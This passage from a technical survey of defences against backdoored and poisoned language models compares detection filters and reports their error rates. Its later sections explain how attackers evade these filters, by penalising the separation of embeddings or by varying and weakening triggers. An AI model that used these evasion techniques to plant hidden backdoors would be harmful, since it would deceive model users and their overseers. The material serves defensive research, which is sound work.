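| layer 12 only | 0.03% | 88.69% | 89.49% | 100.00% |
| layer 6 only | 12.80% | 76.77% | 3.02% | 0.03% |
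| mean of all, rescaled | 0.00% | 4.89% | 28.45% | 0.00% |
| maximum of all, rescaled | 0.00% | 0.27% | 2.80% | 0.00% |

Rescaling helped the maximum mainly against RIPPLES, where the maximum had a FAR of 6.37% without it. But when the mean was used, rescaling raised the average FAR over the four attacks from 4.88% to 8.34%.

Embedding poisoning also shows how a detector with a fairly high AUROC can be useless in practice. At layer 12, the distance score had an AUROC of 78.61% against this attack but missed every triggered input. Triggered inputs usually had larger distances than clean ones, but the threshold flagged only the furthest 5% of clean texts, and every triggered input fell below it.

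### The first tests

In the main tests, Chen and colleagues ran six attacks on BERT for each of three datasets: SST-2, IMDB and a set of tweets labelled offensive or not. The rates cover only inputs that the classifier labelled "positive" or "non-offensive", the labels worth protecting. The table shows the mean FAR.

| Detector | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 0.51% | 3.12% | 9.47% |
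| RAP | 9.31% | 13.62% | 18.58% |
| ONION | 39.53% | 25.09% | 67.69% |
| STRIP | 77.40% | 27.20% | 36.52% |

DAN's FRR averaged 6.00% on SST-2, 5.18% on IMDB and 6.21% on Twitter, slightly above the 5% target. On SST-2 and Twitter, it was about one percentage point higher than RAP's, which is too small a difference to explain the gap in FAR between the two methods.

On Twitter, DAN did clearly worse against embedding poisoning than its average there. It let through 30.09% of inputs triggered by this attack, and about 21% for a variant that the attacker trains on Wikipedia text. RAP let through 42.69% for the original attack and 8.20% for the variant. Tweets contain a lot of slang, misspellings and usernames, so clean tweets may already vary so much that one altered word vector hardly stands out.

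DAN did best when the user fine-tuned the poisoned model before using it. With models poisoned on IMDB or Yelp and then fine-tuned on clean SST-2 data, its mean FAR was 0.01% or less, while RAP's was 21.56% and 79.06%. RAP relies on the backdoor making the model's confidence hard to shift. Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor enough that this no longer holds, but the trigger remains detectable in the embeddings. DAN also detected at least 99.5% of triggered inputs in three tests of backdoors planted during pre-training, before the attacker knew what the model would be used for.

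Results varied more on other models. The mean FAR was 1.13% on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and 9.84% on the newer DeBERTa, where 44.92% of inputs with the fixed-sentence trigger went undetected.

All of these attacks insert words or sentences. *Claim-Guided Textual Backdoor Attack for Practical Applications* (2024) reports that DAN also weakened an attack triggered by claims, which survived defences that perturb the input. DAN can filter training data too, but *SEEP* (2024) argues that the defender would first have to know how many samples are clean.

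### An attack trained to look normal

An attacker who expects DAN can penalise the distance between triggered and clean embeddings during training. Chen and colleagues tested this with three attacks on SST-2, applying the penalty at every layer.

| Attack | DAN's FAR, no penalty | DAN's FAR, with penalty | RAP's FAR, with penalty | ASR with penalty, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare word | 0.00% | 1.48% | 98.74% | 100.00% |
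| fixed sentence | 0.27% | 10.16% | 98.75% | 99.89% |
| embedding poisoning | 0.00% | 0.00% | 73.00% | 99.67% |

With the penalty, the ASR stayed above 99%, and clean accuracy was no lower than the 91.60% of a model without a backdoor. But the penalty did little to help the attack evade DAN. The triggered embeddings moved much closer to the clean ones overall but stayed far away at a few layers, and DAN detects them there by taking the maximum across layers. A penalty on the last layer alone, as in earlier work on images, didn't help at all.

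This is good evidence that a simple distance penalty isn't enough to evade DAN. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because DAN's developers designed the test and the penalty didn't target DAN's score directly. The 10.16% for the fixed sentence shows that even this penalty can partly hide a backdoor in the embeddings.

### Retests on the same model

*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) retested DAN on BERT. DAN's lead author co-wrote *BadActs*, so a hostile or careless reimplementation is unlikely to explain the results. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) retested DAN on four models, including three-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Qwen. The table gives DAN's AUROC on SST-2, in per cent.

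| Model and test | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Style | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yi and colleagues | 70.42 | 64.63 | 72.94 | 79.11 |
| BERT, Hu and colleagues | 90.97 | 57.96 | 79.75 | 77.19 |
| LLaMA, Hu and colleagues | 62.21 | 59.31 | 77.82 | 70.73 |
| Qwen, Hu and colleagues | 64.66 | 55.42 | 80.83 | 67.46 |

In the original test by Chen and colleagues, DAN missed no inputs with a rare-word trigger on BERT. Hu and colleagues measured a FAR of 40.68% for the same kind of attack on the same model and dataset. Both retests poisoned 20% of the training data instead of 10% and trained for five passes over the data instead of three. The trigger sentence also differed. None of these changes seems large enough to explain the drop in detection, and a defender can't control any of them.

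Yi and colleagues blame the high number of dimensions, which makes distances more alike. That may contribute, but BERT had just as many dimensions in the original tests.

LLaMA and Qwen pose an additional problem because they have no CLS vector. They process text from left to right, so the first token's vector contains no information about later words. A detector has to use another summary, such as the last token's vector. Pre-training also doesn't train that vector to summarise a whole text for classification. DAN's FAR for the rare-word trigger was 88.82% on LLaMA and 87.61% on Qwen.

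The CLS vector may not be the best summary of an input, even in models that have one. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on SST-2 and used Mahalanobis distance to pick out newsgroup posts. The last layer's CLS vector gave an AUROC of 90.48%. Averaging the vectors of all tokens at all layers raised it to 99.99%.

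### Honest text can lie just as far out

Those newsgroup posts contained no trigger. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a text is, and a trigger is only one reason a text might be unusual. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) used the same nearest-class formula to find requests that a dialogue system wasn't built to handle. With RoBERTa and a system that recognises 150 kinds of request, the AUROC was 98.4%.

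The same sensitivity produces false alarms when a user's clean texts don't represent the texts that arrive later. The RoBERTa experiments also tested how well the detector separates clean IMDB reviews from SST-2 texts when the model was trained on SST-2. Both datasets contain film reviews, but SST-2 texts average 19 words and IMDB reviews 230. The AUROC was 69.86% with the last CLS vector and 97.57% with the averaged embedding. A detector using the averaged embedding would probably reject most of the IMDB reviews, so the better embedding also causes more false alarms.

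DAN's reported false alarm rates are therefore close to a best case, since its validation and test texts came from the same datasets. Even with matching data, DAN's FRR averaged 40.55% in Hu and colleagues' tests on AG's News, although they had set its threshold for 5%.

A small validation set may also have too few texts for the covariance matrix to have an ordinary inverse. In SST-2, for example, 80% of the validation set is fewer than 720 sentences, but a BERT embedding has 768 dimensions. The estimated variance is then zero in some directions, and the distance depends on what the software uses in place of the inverse.

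One remedy is to collect clean texts from the service's real traffic and update them as topics change. Someone then has to check the texts for triggered inputs, because including them would make the detector treat the trigger as normal.

### Counting neurons and choosing layers

The detector in BadActs replaces one distance in many dimensions with many separate checks. For every neuron in the outputs of the model's layers, the defender records the mean and standard deviation of its activation on clean texts. The score of a new input is the share of neurons that stay within three standard deviations:

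$$\text{NAS}(x)=\frac{1}{Ld}\sum_{i=1}^{Ld}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_i-\mu_i|\le 3\sigma_i\,\big]$$

L is the number of layers, d the number of neurons in each layer, and r_i the activation of neuron i. BERT has 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons. If each neuron's activation followed a bell curve, a typical clean text would put about 25 of them out of range and score 99.7%. A triggered input that put 200 out of range would score 97.8%. The defender flags inputs with low scores.

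This method needs no covariance matrix, so it avoids the problem of too few clean texts, but it can miss an input whose activations are each normal but form an unusual combination. On BERT, over four datasets and four attacks, its AUROC averaged 95.80%, against 86.09% for DAN, and it beat DAN in 13 of the 16 cases. Changing the cut-off from three standard deviations to two, four or five made little difference, with the average staying between 92% and 96%.

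Yi and colleagues also made false alarms less harmful. BadActs pulls the activations of flagged inputs back into a range learned from clean texts and still lets the model answer, so the defender can tolerate flagging 20% of clean inputs. Clean accuracy averaged 93.10%, compared with 94.28% for models without a backdoor, and the mean attack success rate was 23.90%. When the attacker added a penalty that pulled triggered activations towards clean ones, the share of triggered inputs that the model classified correctly fell by 1 to 14 percentage points.

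Hu and colleagues kept the Mahalanobis distance and changed what goes into it. Their detector measures it at only three layers, the ones where the clean classes are most distinct. It uses a single mean for all classes, and it shrinks the covariance estimate towards a simpler matrix, which makes it stable with few texts. It also adds a second score, based on how the embedding changes from each layer to the next. Stacking these changes in a matrix gives singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, and the score is

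$$S_{SS}(x)=\frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}$$

A high ratio means the embedding moves along nearly the same line at every step. The method is named after spectral signatures, but it compares the layers of one input, while the original method compares the samples of one class. The final score weights distance at 90% and this ratio at 10%.

Averaged over three datasets, four attacks and four models, the results were:

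| Detector | AUROC | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 84.05% | 48.41% | 17.58% |
| BadActs | 94.58% | 32.54% | 5.21% |
| DUP | 98.13% | 6.34% | 5.90% |

Most of the improvement comes from the distance score. Removing the second score changed the AUROC on SST-2 by less than 1.3 points in 11 of 12 tests. The exception was the rare-word attack on BART, where the AUROC fell from 99.27% to 85.71%. The choice of layers mattered more. Using every layer cut the AUROC for the rare-word attack on LLaMA from 94.39% to 80.01%. Even with the best three layers, 32.13% of the triggered inputs in that test went undetected.

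Choosing layers by how well they separate clean classes could miss attacks that DAN's maximum was meant to catch. The classes are usually most distinct near the top of a fine-tuned model, but RIPPLES is clearest at layer 6 and nearly invisible at layer 12. DUP's tests cover four attacks but leave out RIPPLES and both of the attacks that show up from the first layer, so DUP's advantage over DAN may not extend to them.

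### When the trigger is an ordinary fact

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani measured Mahalanobis distance on larger language models with planted backdoors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). In the simplest backdoor, a fixed tag in the prompt made the model reply with a hostile sentence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the distance had an AUROC of 79.0% after 1,024 training examples and 97.3% after 4,096, so the separation grew as the model learned the backdoor more firmly.

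The second trigger was the fact that the user was a software engineer. Each prompt to Gemma, a model with two billion parameters, included a short biography of the user. The backdoor activated on 97% of triggered inputs, but the AUROC for detecting them was only 55.4%, barely better than chance. Clean prompts also contained biographies, and a software engineer's is no more unusual than a nurse's.

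Their alternative tests what the model's answer depends on. The defender makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records how the loss changes on the new input and on a set of trusted examples. If the model handles the input in the usual way, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the loss on the trusted examples. If it relies on a backdoor, the correlation should be weak. This method raised the AUROC for the biography trigger to 98.2%, and none of their language-model tests scored more than a tenth of a point below that.

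The method needs many passes and gradient calculations, whereas a distance score needs one pass. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first running a distance check with a low threshold, then applying the method only to the inputs that check flags. This saves computation when the trigger makes a text unusual. For the biography trigger, however, the distance check would have to flag a large share of all inputs to catch most of the triggered ones.

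*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead gives the same prompts to the suspect model and a matched reference model, then measures how far their activations differ. An unusual but harmless topic should affect both models in similar ways, which could reduce the false alarms seen with DAN. In one test, the backdoor activated when a prompt expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and the defender searched 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. The relevant group's score entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, while the backdoor was still misfiring on ordinary prompts. This kind of search can point to a suspicious topic before anyone has seen a triggered input, if at least one group of prompts is close to the trigger.

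## What each filter must know in advance, and how often it errs

Every filter so far depends on something the defender may not have, such as a limit on the amount of poison or a set of clean texts. The table lists these requirements, including those of two filters designed to require less. SEEP needs no clean data and no estimate of p. *PKAD* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) inspects the data before anyone trains a model on them.

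| Filter | Clean reference data | Training on the suspect data | What else the defender must supply or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | none | yes | a size or silhouette threshold; poison is a clear minority of its class |
| Spectral signatures | none | yes | an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples |
| SPECTRE | none | yes | an estimate of p |
| CCA-UD | a few samples from every class | yes | DBSCAN's two parameters |
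| CUBE | none | yes | poison is smaller than the largest clean cluster with the same label |
| DAN | a clean set for the task | no, the model is already finished | an acceptable FRR; for filtering training data, the number of clean samples |
| SEEP | none | yes, recording confidence after every pass | a share of samples to start from and a stopping threshold |
| PKAD | none | no | a guess at p; wrong labels on the poison; a pre-trained model that knows the task |

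Training a model on the suspect data takes compute, but anyone who has the dataset can do it. An upper limit on the number of poisoned samples is harder to obtain, and a bad guess can discard many clean samples. If 100 of 100,000 samples are poisoned and a defender using spectral signatures allows for 5,000, the filter removes 7,500 samples, at least 7,400 of them clean.

Researchers who plant the poison themselves know how much there is. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which tested attacks on networks that process signals as timed pulses, based the filter's removal budget on the true share of poison in the inspected data, about 16.5%.

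Even knowing the true poisoning rate helps little if the filter ranks the samples badly. *TraceGuard* (2026) compared two filters on multimodal data with p = 0.5, and each removed half the data. The one that used the true rate as its cut-off caught 50.80% of the poison, about as much as random removal would, and the ASR after retraining was 20.33%. The other set its own cut-off and caught 92.13% of the poison, and the ASR after retraining was 4.40%.

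### A shared test on four text datasets

*SEEP* reports tests of four attacks against BERT on each of four datasets. The datasets were a larger version of SST-2 (67,349 training texts), OLID (11,916 tweets labelled as offensive or not), AG News (108,000 articles) and QNLI (100,000 pairs of a question and a sentence that may or may not answer it). Three attacks used familiar triggers: rare words, a fixed sentence and a syntax pattern. The fourth, LWS, replaces ordinary words with synonyms, and the combination of replacements is the trigger.

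The stated poison rate is 20%, but the reported error rates and dataset sizes imply about 11% on AG News and OLID. Each cell below gives the FRR, then the FAR, in per cent.

| Dataset and attack | Clustering | DAN | SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare words | 11.36, 43.83 | 3.61, 13.13 | 0.29, 0.00 |
| SST-2, sentence | 11.13, 44.50 | 3.09, 12.25 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| SST-2, syntax | 6.66, 31.89 | 29.58, 95.61 | 5.76, 0.10 |
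| SST-2, LWS | 14.67, 90.69 | 20.19, 72.87 | 5.73, 9.53 |
| OLID, rare words | 27.74, 99.96 | 5.37, 11.18 | 2.58, 0.11 |
| OLID, sentence | 36.03, 99.96 | 11.10, 3.92 | 10.09, 0.04 |
| OLID, syntax | 15.21, 21.93 | 9.93, 0.76 | 9.83, 0.38 |
| OLID, LWS | 3.25, 14.37 | 5.22, 22.22 | 1.26, 6.33 |
| AG News, rare words | 33.38, 99.99 | 12.37, 0.04 | 12.38, 0.08 |
| AG News, sentence | 35.75, 99.73 | 22.92, 0.00 | 22.95, 0.11 |
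| AG News, syntax | 31.56, 99.91 | 7.58, 0.07 | 7.62, 0.25 |
| AG News, LWS | 29.36, 99.95 | 10.88, 1.92 | 10.55, 0.62 |
| QNLI, rare words | 5.45, 39.84 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| QNLI, sentence | 10.12, 39.16 | 0.29, 0.01 | 0.29, 0.00 |
| QNLI, syntax | 7.46, 30.42 | 3.28, 11.89 | 0.71, 1.60 |
| QNLI, LWS | 11.03, 100.00 | 0.55, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.25 |

SEEP had the lowest average FAR on every dataset. DAN did about as well on AG News but missed most of the poisoned samples in the syntax and LWS tests on SST-2. The clustering baseline, a version of activation clustering, missed over 99% of the poisoned samples in all four AG News tests and all of them in the LWS test on QNLI.

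Both baselines require the number of samples to discard as an input. *SEEP* reports setting this number to match the number its own method discards. DAN's error rates are consistent with this, but several of the clustering baseline's are not. In the rare-word test on AG News, the clustering error rates imply about 32,000 discarded articles, compared with 23,848 for SEEP. The clustering figures should therefore be treated with some caution.

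The testers then retrained BERT on the filtered data. The next table shows the ASR averaged over the four attacks. The last row is for a model trained on data without any poison. This model still gives some triggered inputs the target label by mistake.

| Training data | SST-2 | OLID | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 98.4% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| filtered by clustering | 98.2% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
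| filtered by DAN | 98.4% | 77.5% | 25.2% | 30.2% |
| filtered by SEEP | 12.3% | 50.4% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| no poison | 10.5% | 43.2% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

SEEP's 50.4% on OLID is only about 7 points above the clean model's rate. Its false alarms also did little harm. In the fixed-sentence test on AG News, it discarded about 22,000 clean articles, but clean accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.4%.

### Why clustering kept the poison

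*SEEP* explains the clustering baseline's failure only by pointing to plots of the embeddings, but the error rates suggest a cause. In the rare-word test on AG News, the baseline discarded a third of the clean articles but only 0.01% of the poisoned ones. Discarding articles at random at the same rate would have caught about a third of the poison. Nearly all the poisoned articles must have been in the groups the baseline kept.

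K-means probably split each news category by subject, and the poison fell into the larger cluster, which the filter keeps. The same explanation fits the LWS test on QNLI, where the baseline discarded 11% of the clean pairs and none of the poison.

On SST-2, a plot of the rare-word attack shows two separate groups of outliers. K-means with k = 2 can isolate only one of them, which may be why it missed 44% of the poisoned examples there.

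The embeddings did contain enough information to find the poison. SEEP also searches the last layer's embeddings, and it missed less than 1% of the poison in every AG News test.

### How SEEP finds poison from a few examples

SEEP starts with a few samples that are very likely to be poisoned and looks for others near them. It finds the first ones from the model's confidence during training. A backdoored model becomes extremely confident about poisoned samples. After each pass over the data, the defender records the probability P that the model gives to each sample's label, and then computes

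$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{1-P(y_i\mid x_i;\theta_e)}$$

E is the number of passes, and θ_e are the model's weights after pass e. Suppose the probabilities for a poisoned review are 0.99, 0.999 and 0.999, and those for a clean one are 0.90, 0.98 and 0.99. Their plain averages are close, at 0.996 and 0.957, but their scores are 700 and about 53.

The 1% of samples with the highest scores become the seeds. For each seed, the defender finds the five nearest neighbours in embedding space and adds them to a list of suspects, then repeats the search from every suspect. The search stops when the new suspects have, on average, very few seeds near them.

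Both steps are necessary. Against LWS on SST-2, the full method left an ASR of 29.4%, while discarding the same number of samples by score alone left an ASR of 95.6%. The scoring formula also matters. When the testers chose seeds by plain average probability in the LWS test on QNLI, some clean samples became seeds, and the search spread to 87.93% of the clean data.

SEEP doesn't require the defender to know p, but it uses 1% of the data as seeds, and these can all be poisoned only if p is at least 1%. If p is 0.1%, at least nine in ten seeds are clean, and the search spreads from those too. At 1%, the lowest rate tested, SEEP cut the ASR of LWS from 83.9% to 26.3% on SST-2 and from 95.1% to 29.6% on QNLI. SEEP's developers chose its settings using the rare-word attack on SST-2, so its perfect FAR in that test is not independent evidence.

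### PKAD: checking labels with a model that hasn't seen the data

PKAD avoids training on the suspect data by using a pre-trained language model, which in the main tests was a seven-billion-parameter version of Gemma. A model with general knowledge can detect that a sports article is mislabelled "World" without learning the trigger.

The defender gives Gemma each text with an instruction to classify it, and records the embeddings at every layer. PKAD picks the layer where the classes lie furthest apart and measures the Mahalanobis distance d_c(x) from each text to the mean of each class c. A text with the label y then scores

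$$m(x)=d_y(x)-\min_c d_c(x)$$

The score is zero if the text is closest to the class it is labeled with. On AG News, choosing the closest class by embedding classified 87.95% of clean articles correctly, while Gemma's own answers were correct for 60.58%.

Many clean texts still score above zero, so PKAD treats only the highest-scoring ones as likely poison. If q is the share of the dataset with a score above zero and p̂ is the defender's guess at the poison rate, PKAD selects this fraction of them:

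$$r=\left(\frac{\hat p}{q-\hat p}\right)^{4/3}$$

With q = 0.14 and p̂ = 0.03, r is about 0.18, so the first list of suspects contains about 2.5% of the dataset. PKAD then fits a linear classifier that separates these suspects from the texts that scored zero. Poisoned samples have a trigger in common as well as wrong labels, so the classifier can find some that the first step missed. PKAD applies the classifier to the whole dataset, adds the new suspects and repeats until the list stops changing.

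Chen, Cao and colleagues tested this on six datasets with four attacks each, at p = 0.02. After filtering, the ASR was below 6% in 18 of the 24 tests. The worst result was 50%, for a syntax trigger on BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe chatbot answers. On TREC, a dataset of questions labelled by type, PKAD brought the ASR to zero for all four attacks, while CUBE left it between 90% and 100%. The TREC figures are all multiples of 10%, so they may come from only ten triggered inputs.

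DAN did much better here than in SEEP's comparison, with an ASR of zero for three of the four attacks on AG News. It had a full set of clean validation texts and was screening live inputs, as its developers intended.

A wrong guess at p can make PKAD much less effective. When rare-word poison made up 10% of SST-2, PKAD caught only 52.77% of the poison with a guess of 2%. With the correct guess, it caught 94.07% and wrongly removed 3.62% of the clean texts. When the guess was too high, at 10% for a set of financial news sentences with p = 2%, PKAD removed 17.91% of the clean data.

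The choice of pre-trained model matters even more. On SST-2, Gemma's embeddings exposed 94.83% of the rare-word poison, but those of a Llama 2 model of similar size exposed only 19.63%. Newer models are better at these tasks, so this probably matters less now. Clean-label poison is a more basic problem. Its labels are correct, so the first step has nothing to detect. Chen, Cao and colleagues leave it to future work.

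### Newer tests find more false alarms

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested CUBE on four question-answering datasets with Llama 2 and p = 0.1. CUBE caught at least 98% of the poison and cut the ASR to zero in all 16 tests. Its recall and F1 scores imply that only about 19% to 55% of the samples it discarded were poisoned. On data with no poison, it discarded 27% of the samples on average and 43% on the worst dataset.

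Zhao and colleagues' own filter, which scores each sample's gradient and needs no clusters, discarded about 3% of the same clean data. They also found that CUBE did poorly when more than half of a dataset was poisoned, as expected from its largest-cluster rule.

*RPP* (2026) compared older filters on ten attacks, several of them known image attacks. Activation clustering had a FAR between 2.2% and 90.7%, depending on the attack, and an FRR between 2.8% and 26.7%. Spectral signatures had a FAR between 6.9% and 87.9% and an FRR between 4.2% and 20.1%.

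*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes a newer filter that did about as well as SEEP against rare-word and syntax attacks on SST-2. Its developers had no code for SEEP and followed the published settings, so small differences between the two filters' results mean little.

### When most flagged samples are clean

By these standards, an FRR of 5% is fairly good. But most tests use far more poison than a careful attacker would, which makes a list of flagged samples look more reliable than it would be in practice. The share of flagged samples that are really poisoned is

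$$\frac{p\,(1-\text{FAR})}{p\,(1-\text{FAR})+(1-p)\,\text{FRR}}$$

The table applies this to 100,000 samples and a filter with an FRR of 5% and a FAR of 1%.

| | p = 20% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples flagged | 19,800 | 990 | 99 |
| Clean samples flagged | 4,000 | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| Share of flagged samples that are poisoned | 83% | 17% | 2% |
| Poisoned samples missed | 200 | 10 | 1 |

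At p = 0.1%, an average of one in 50 flagged samples would be poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the FRR would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The number of flagged samples is also a poor indicator of whether there has been an attack. The filter would flag 5,000 samples in a dataset with no poison, 5,094 at p = 0.1% and 5,940 at p = 1%. A defender couldn't tell these cases apart without knowing the filter's exact FRR on this dataset.

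The base rate doesn't matter much if the defender discards everything the filter flags. Losing 5% of the clean data usually reduces accuracy only slightly, unless most of the lost samples come from one topic. The base rate is a much bigger problem when people have to check the flagged samples, or when the defender wants to know who supplied the poison.

### Counting the poison that remains

The number of poisoned samples a filter misses matters more than the share it removes, because a backdoor seems to need a certain number of them, however much clean data there is.

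The best evidence comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made the models write gibberish after a trigger. 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

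Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the ASR. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that use software tools, also found that whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with their share of the data.

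These results are compatible with Le and colleagues' finding that the share of clean samples left after filtering predicts safety better than recall does. Their filters always removed 10% or 15% of the data, so a higher clean share meant that fewer poisoned samples remained.

The number of poisoned samples a backdoor needs varies between attacks. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack success rate (ASR) against a speech classifier, and removing 99% of the poison still left 54 recordings. In the LWS test on AG News, DAN removed 98% of the poison, but the roughly 230 samples it missed kept the ASR at 94.9%. SEEP missed about 75, and the ASR fell to 20.1%.

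A defender can use such numbers to set a rough target for the FAR. If 250 poisoned samples are enough, the FAR has to be below 2.5% when an attacker could have planted 10,000 and below 0.025% when the attacker could have planted a million. The second target is far lower than most of the rates in these tests.

The ASR after filtering also depends on which poisoned samples remain. In the LWS test on SST-2, SEEP missed about 1,200 poisoned samples, but the ASR after retraining was only 29.4%, 7 points above that of a model trained without poison. In the unfiltered test at p = 1%, about 670 poisoned samples gave an ASR of 83.9%. SEEP probably misses the samples whose embeddings lie closest to clean text, and the model may learn less about the trigger from them.

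## Attacks that reduce the separation, and what they cost the attacker

Most of the attackers in the tests so far did not try to hide from an embedding filter. An attacker who expects one can try to, because the attacker's goal does not require poisoned samples to have embeddings far from those of clean samples. In the DAN example, the classifier would also have labelled the triggered review positive if its embedding had been at the mean of the clean positive reviews, and no distance score could then have distinguished it from a genuine one.

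How an attacker can reduce the separation depends on what they control. An attacker who trains the model before releasing it can penalise the separation directly, while one who only contributes data can only supply samples that make the easiest solution for the model to learn less conspicuous. The main studies of both situations, from 2019 and 2022, used small image classifiers. They are useful as history and as proof that separation can fail, but little can be inferred about current text models from their exact numbers.

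### Attackers who train the model

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, penalised a model during training whenever a second network could tell the embeddings of triggered images from those of clean ones. They then ran activation clustering and compared its two groups with the true split between clean and poisoned images, using the adjusted Rand index (1 for a perfect match, about 0 for a random grouping). They also removed the group with the larger share of poisoned images, retrained the model and measured the attack success rate.

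| Network and images | Match, ordinary backdoor | Match, hidden backdoor | ASR after filtering, ordinary | ASR after filtering, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.1% | 74.3% |

Even a match of 0.64, which is far better than chance, left enough poison for the backdoor to work about three times in four.

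Spectral signatures did no better. The filter left 47% to 69% of the poisoned images in place, compared with at most 2.4% for the ordinary backdoors, and the attack success rate after retraining was about 90% or higher. On CIFAR-10, the filter left 47% of the poison on one network and 63% on the other. It removed roughly 46% of the target class, so removing the same number of images from that class at random would have left about 54% of the poison.

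These results are less damaging for a defender who holds the training data. The attacker's weights concealed the backdoor, and the poisoned images were the same in both versions. A defender who trains a new model on those images gets the ordinary backdoor, which both filters removed almost completely.

The user of a finished model doesn't have that option, but Tan and Shokri hid the backdoor only in the layer that the filters inspect. DAN's developers tested an attack that penalised distance at every layer of BERT, and their detector still caught about 90% or more of the triggered inputs.

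### Attackers who can only add data

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, studied attackers who do not alter the training process. (An earlier version was titled *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. A different Qi group wrote *Hidden Killer*.) A model may separate poisoned samples because the trigger predicts the target label so reliably. An attacker can make the trigger less reliable in the training data, so that the model has to combine it with the rest of the image and the poisoned embeddings move closer to the clean ones. The attacker can also vary the trigger between samples so that the poisoned samples have less in common.

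The researchers applied this idea to two older attacks on CIFAR-10. One blends a faint picture into the whole image, and the other adds a small patch. Each attack used 150 poisoned images with false labels, 0.3% of the dataset. The researchers tested three familiar filters and SCAn, which checks whether two normal distributions fit a class better than one. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each filter caught.

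| Filter | Blended picture, ordinary | Blended picture, hidden | Patch, ordinary | Patch, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

After filtering and retraining, the hidden blended attack still had a success rate between 62% and 78%, and the hidden patch attack had a success rate of 93% or more. Clean accuracy was within half a point of that of a model trained without poison.

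SPECTRE gives the clearest evidence because it caught at least 96% of the poison in each of the six older attacks that Qi and colleagues tried. Activation clustering and SCAn had already missed the ordinary blended attack, so their failure to catch its hidden version adds no new evidence.

The researchers could still separate clean from poisoned images in the hidden attacks, with some overlap, by fitting a linear boundary using the true labels. A defender doesn't have those labels, but a better filter could use the remaining difference to find some of the poison.

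### How much reliability the attacker gives up

A trigger that predicts the target label less reliably leaves a fainter trace in the embeddings, but the model also learns a weaker backdoor. Qi and colleagues measured this trade-off by weakening the link between trigger and label in nine steps while keeping the number of poisoned images with false labels at 150. The table gives their results for the blended attack against SPECTRE. Even at step 0, the trigger varied between samples, so SPECTRE caught less than it did against the ordinary attack.

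| Step | ASR, no defence | Poison caught by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 3 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 6 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 9 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

By step 4, the attacker had lost 15 points of ASR and escaped the filter completely. Weakening the attack further only made the backdoor less reliable. At several steps, the ASR was up to 8 points higher after filtering than before, although SPECTRE had removed no poison. Differences of that size are probably due to chance, since each figure is an average of only three runs.

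Hiding the patch attack lowers its ASR much less. The hidden version had an ASR of 97.5%, against 99.9% for the ordinary one, and SPECTRE caught none of its poisoned samples. One reason for the small drop is that the attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time than in the training data, which recovers much of the lost reliability. Without the stronger trigger or the variation between samples, the blended attack's ASR was only 52.1%.

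Adding more poison to strengthen a weak backdoor can make the attack easier to detect. With 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150, the filters began to detect the hidden attacks again, because the trigger appeared often enough for the model to learn a strong response to it.

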